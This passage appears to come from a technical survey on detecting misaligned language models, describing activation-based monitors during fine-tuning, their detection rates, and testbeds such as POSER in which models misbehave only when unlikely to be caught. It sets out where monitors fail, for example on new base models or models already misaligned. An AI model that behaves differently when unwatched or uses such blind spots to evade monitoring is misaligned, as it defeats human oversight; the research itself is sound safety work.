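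Comparing the edited Gemma with the original model did reveal the change. Messenger computed the cosine between the harmful-versus-harmless directions before and after the edit. It averaged 0.84 but fell to 0.70 in some layers, below his limit of 0.8 for a genuine match. This check requires a trusted copy of the original, and it did not detect the compliant fine-tuned model that had scored 5.45, because that model's direction was intact.

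Across all 14 models, those with lower scores tended to comply more, but the correlation was moderate (−0.55, p = 0.043). The rank correlation was −0.42 and could easily have arisen by chance. A developer who can run the model would learn more from the 20 harmful requests in Messenger's behavioural test than from the score, unless someone had trained the model to pass such tests.

### Following a model through fine-tuning

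A developer can get many rows of data from one model by saving copies, called checkpoints, during training. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses checkpoints to predict emergent misalignment. This occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions.

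They first found directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait they wrote five instructions that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each with 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the two average activations, rescaled to length 1. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged the activations, and measured how far the average had moved along each direction since training began:

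$$\Delta s_t = (\bar h_{\text{now}} - \bar h_{\text{start}})^\top d_t.$$

Here d_t is the direction for trait t. Dividing the seven numbers by the length of the starting average makes them comparable between models, whose activations differed in length by a factor of about 80. Like the angles to shared anchors, the seven numbers describe models of different widths in the same terms.

The reference value was the share of a checkpoint's answers to 72 open-ended questions that GPT-4o graded as bad. A checkpoint counted as dangerous if this share was above 6%. With so few questions, the share has a standard error of nearly three percentage points, so some labels near the 6% limit must be wrong.

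Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four calibration datasets, three times each, which gave 48 runs and 624 checkpoints. At the end of these runs, a single principal component explained 78.6% of the variation in the seven numbers. Movement along this component meant less harmlessness and helpfulness and more power-seeking. Part of the 78.6% comes from overlap between the trait directions, since the first component still explained up to about 55% when the researchers replaced the real changes with random ones of the same size. The component also reflects fine-tuning in general. On two of the models, training on harmless mathematics moved the activations in the same direction, but less far.

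The researchers fitted a separate regression to each base model's calibration checkpoints and tested it on three other datasets, with 468 checkpoints in all. For comparison with the traits, they compressed the full change in activations to seven PLS components or seven principal components, then applied ridge regression or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. This is one of the few direct tests of PLS on a safety-relevant property.

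| Seven inputs | Regression | AUROC | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traits | Random forest | 0.989 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Traits | Ridge | 0.936 | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| PLS components | Random forest | 0.885 | 38.2% | 1.2% |
| PLS components | Ridge | 0.960 | 19.8% | 2.0% |
| Principal components | Random forest | 0.941 | 58.5% | 0% |
| Principal components | Ridge | 0.957 | 18.0% | 2.0% |

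The traits did best overall, but only with a nonlinear regression. With ridge, the PLS components and the principal components both ranked the checkpoints better than the traits did and raised far fewer false alarms. PLS chooses components for their relation to the labels, but this gave it no clear advantage over principal components. The calibration data also gave little reason to prefer the random forest. When the researchers left out one calibration dataset at a time, the random forest had a lower AUROC on the traits than boosted trees, which later flagged 11.6% of the safe checkpoints.

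The test was easier than you would expect from the number of checkpoints. One of the three datasets made none of the models dangerous. The other two contained harmful professional advice, and the calibration data already included harmful medical advice. A random forest that used only the total distance the activations had moved reached an AUROC of 0.959, though it missed 24% of the dangerous checkpoints.

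When Nghiem and colleagues left the medical advice out of the calibration set and tested on it, the random forest missed 85% of the dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. The Qwen and Gemma result was inevitable because a random forest predicts by averaging calibration reference values. None of the remaining calibration checkpoints for those two models was dangerous, so the predictions could never exceed 6%. When they left out all the advice datasets but added one on reckless sports advice to the calibration set, the monitor missed only 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. The calibration set evidently needs examples of dangerous fine-tuning for each model, but these can be of a different kind from those tested.

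The same sports dataset provided the best control, in which the researchers fine-tuned the models on either dangerous or harmless replies to identical prompts. For Llama, the harmless version moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous one, but its predicted rate of bad answers was 21% as high. Across 24 such runs, the monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones, so it was detecting more than how far the activations had moved.

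The alarm rarely gave an early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behavioural test crossed the limit in four, at the same checkpoint in sixteen, and later in four. In practice, it helps by taking fewer resources than running and grading the behavioural test every ten steps.

### Checkpoints and manufactured models

The 624 calibration checkpoints are far from 624 independent cases. Consecutive checkpoints differ by ten training steps, and a run that goes wrong usually stays wrong. If the 13 checkpoints of a run have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they provide as much information about an overall average as

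$$\frac{13}{1 + 12\rho}$$

independent ones. At ρ = 0.9, that is 1.1, so 48 runs are worth about 53 cases. The runs are related as well, because the three repetitions on a dataset differ only in their random choices, and there are only four base models.

Which checkpoints to leave out of the fit depends on how the developer will use the monitor. For a new fine-tuning run of a model already in use, it makes sense to hold out whole datasets. If the monitor has to work on a new base model, the fit must exclude every checkpoint and modified version of one base model. Nghiem and colleagues tested two larger base models this way. Their monitor transferred well to Phi-4, but on Qwen 14B the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint, and ridge regression missed 34.5%. After it was refitted on runs of Qwen 14B, the monitor missed 16.4%. The traits that mattered most also differed between base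 models, so the seven numbers related to misbehaviour differently in each.

Researchers can add rows by building more models. An early example is POSER, a testbed of 324 pairs of fine-tuned models that Clymer, Juang and Field published in 2024. In each pair, one model behaves well throughout, and the other misbehaves only when it is unlikely to be caught. A detector must identify the misbehaving model using only inputs on which both behave identically. The best of the five methods they tested identified 98% of the misbehaving models.

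Pairing also prevents a detector from succeeding just by recognising fine-tuning, since both models in a pair have been fine-tuned. But the 324 pairs were made in similar ways, so they are not independent examples of how a model can become deceptive, and success on them shows mainly that a method can detect the result of that kind of training. A model that learned to deceive over a long and varied training process might represent deception differently, or not represent it separately at all. Anthropic's researchers raised the same doubt about their sleeper agents.

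The fine-tuning results give this doubt some support. Nghiem and colleagues' monitor measures change from a well-behaved starting point. It failed to detect models that were already misaligned at the start, and refitting did not give a usable balance between misses and false alarms. Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning caused less trouble. The AUROC stayed above 0.92, but the monitor missed about 22% of the dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold.

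Models that become dishonest unprompted are hard to label unless their behavior eventually reveals it. They also have no counterpart that had the same training and stayed honest. The nearest substitute is an earlier checkpoint of the same model, which is a good baseline only if the model was still honest at that point.
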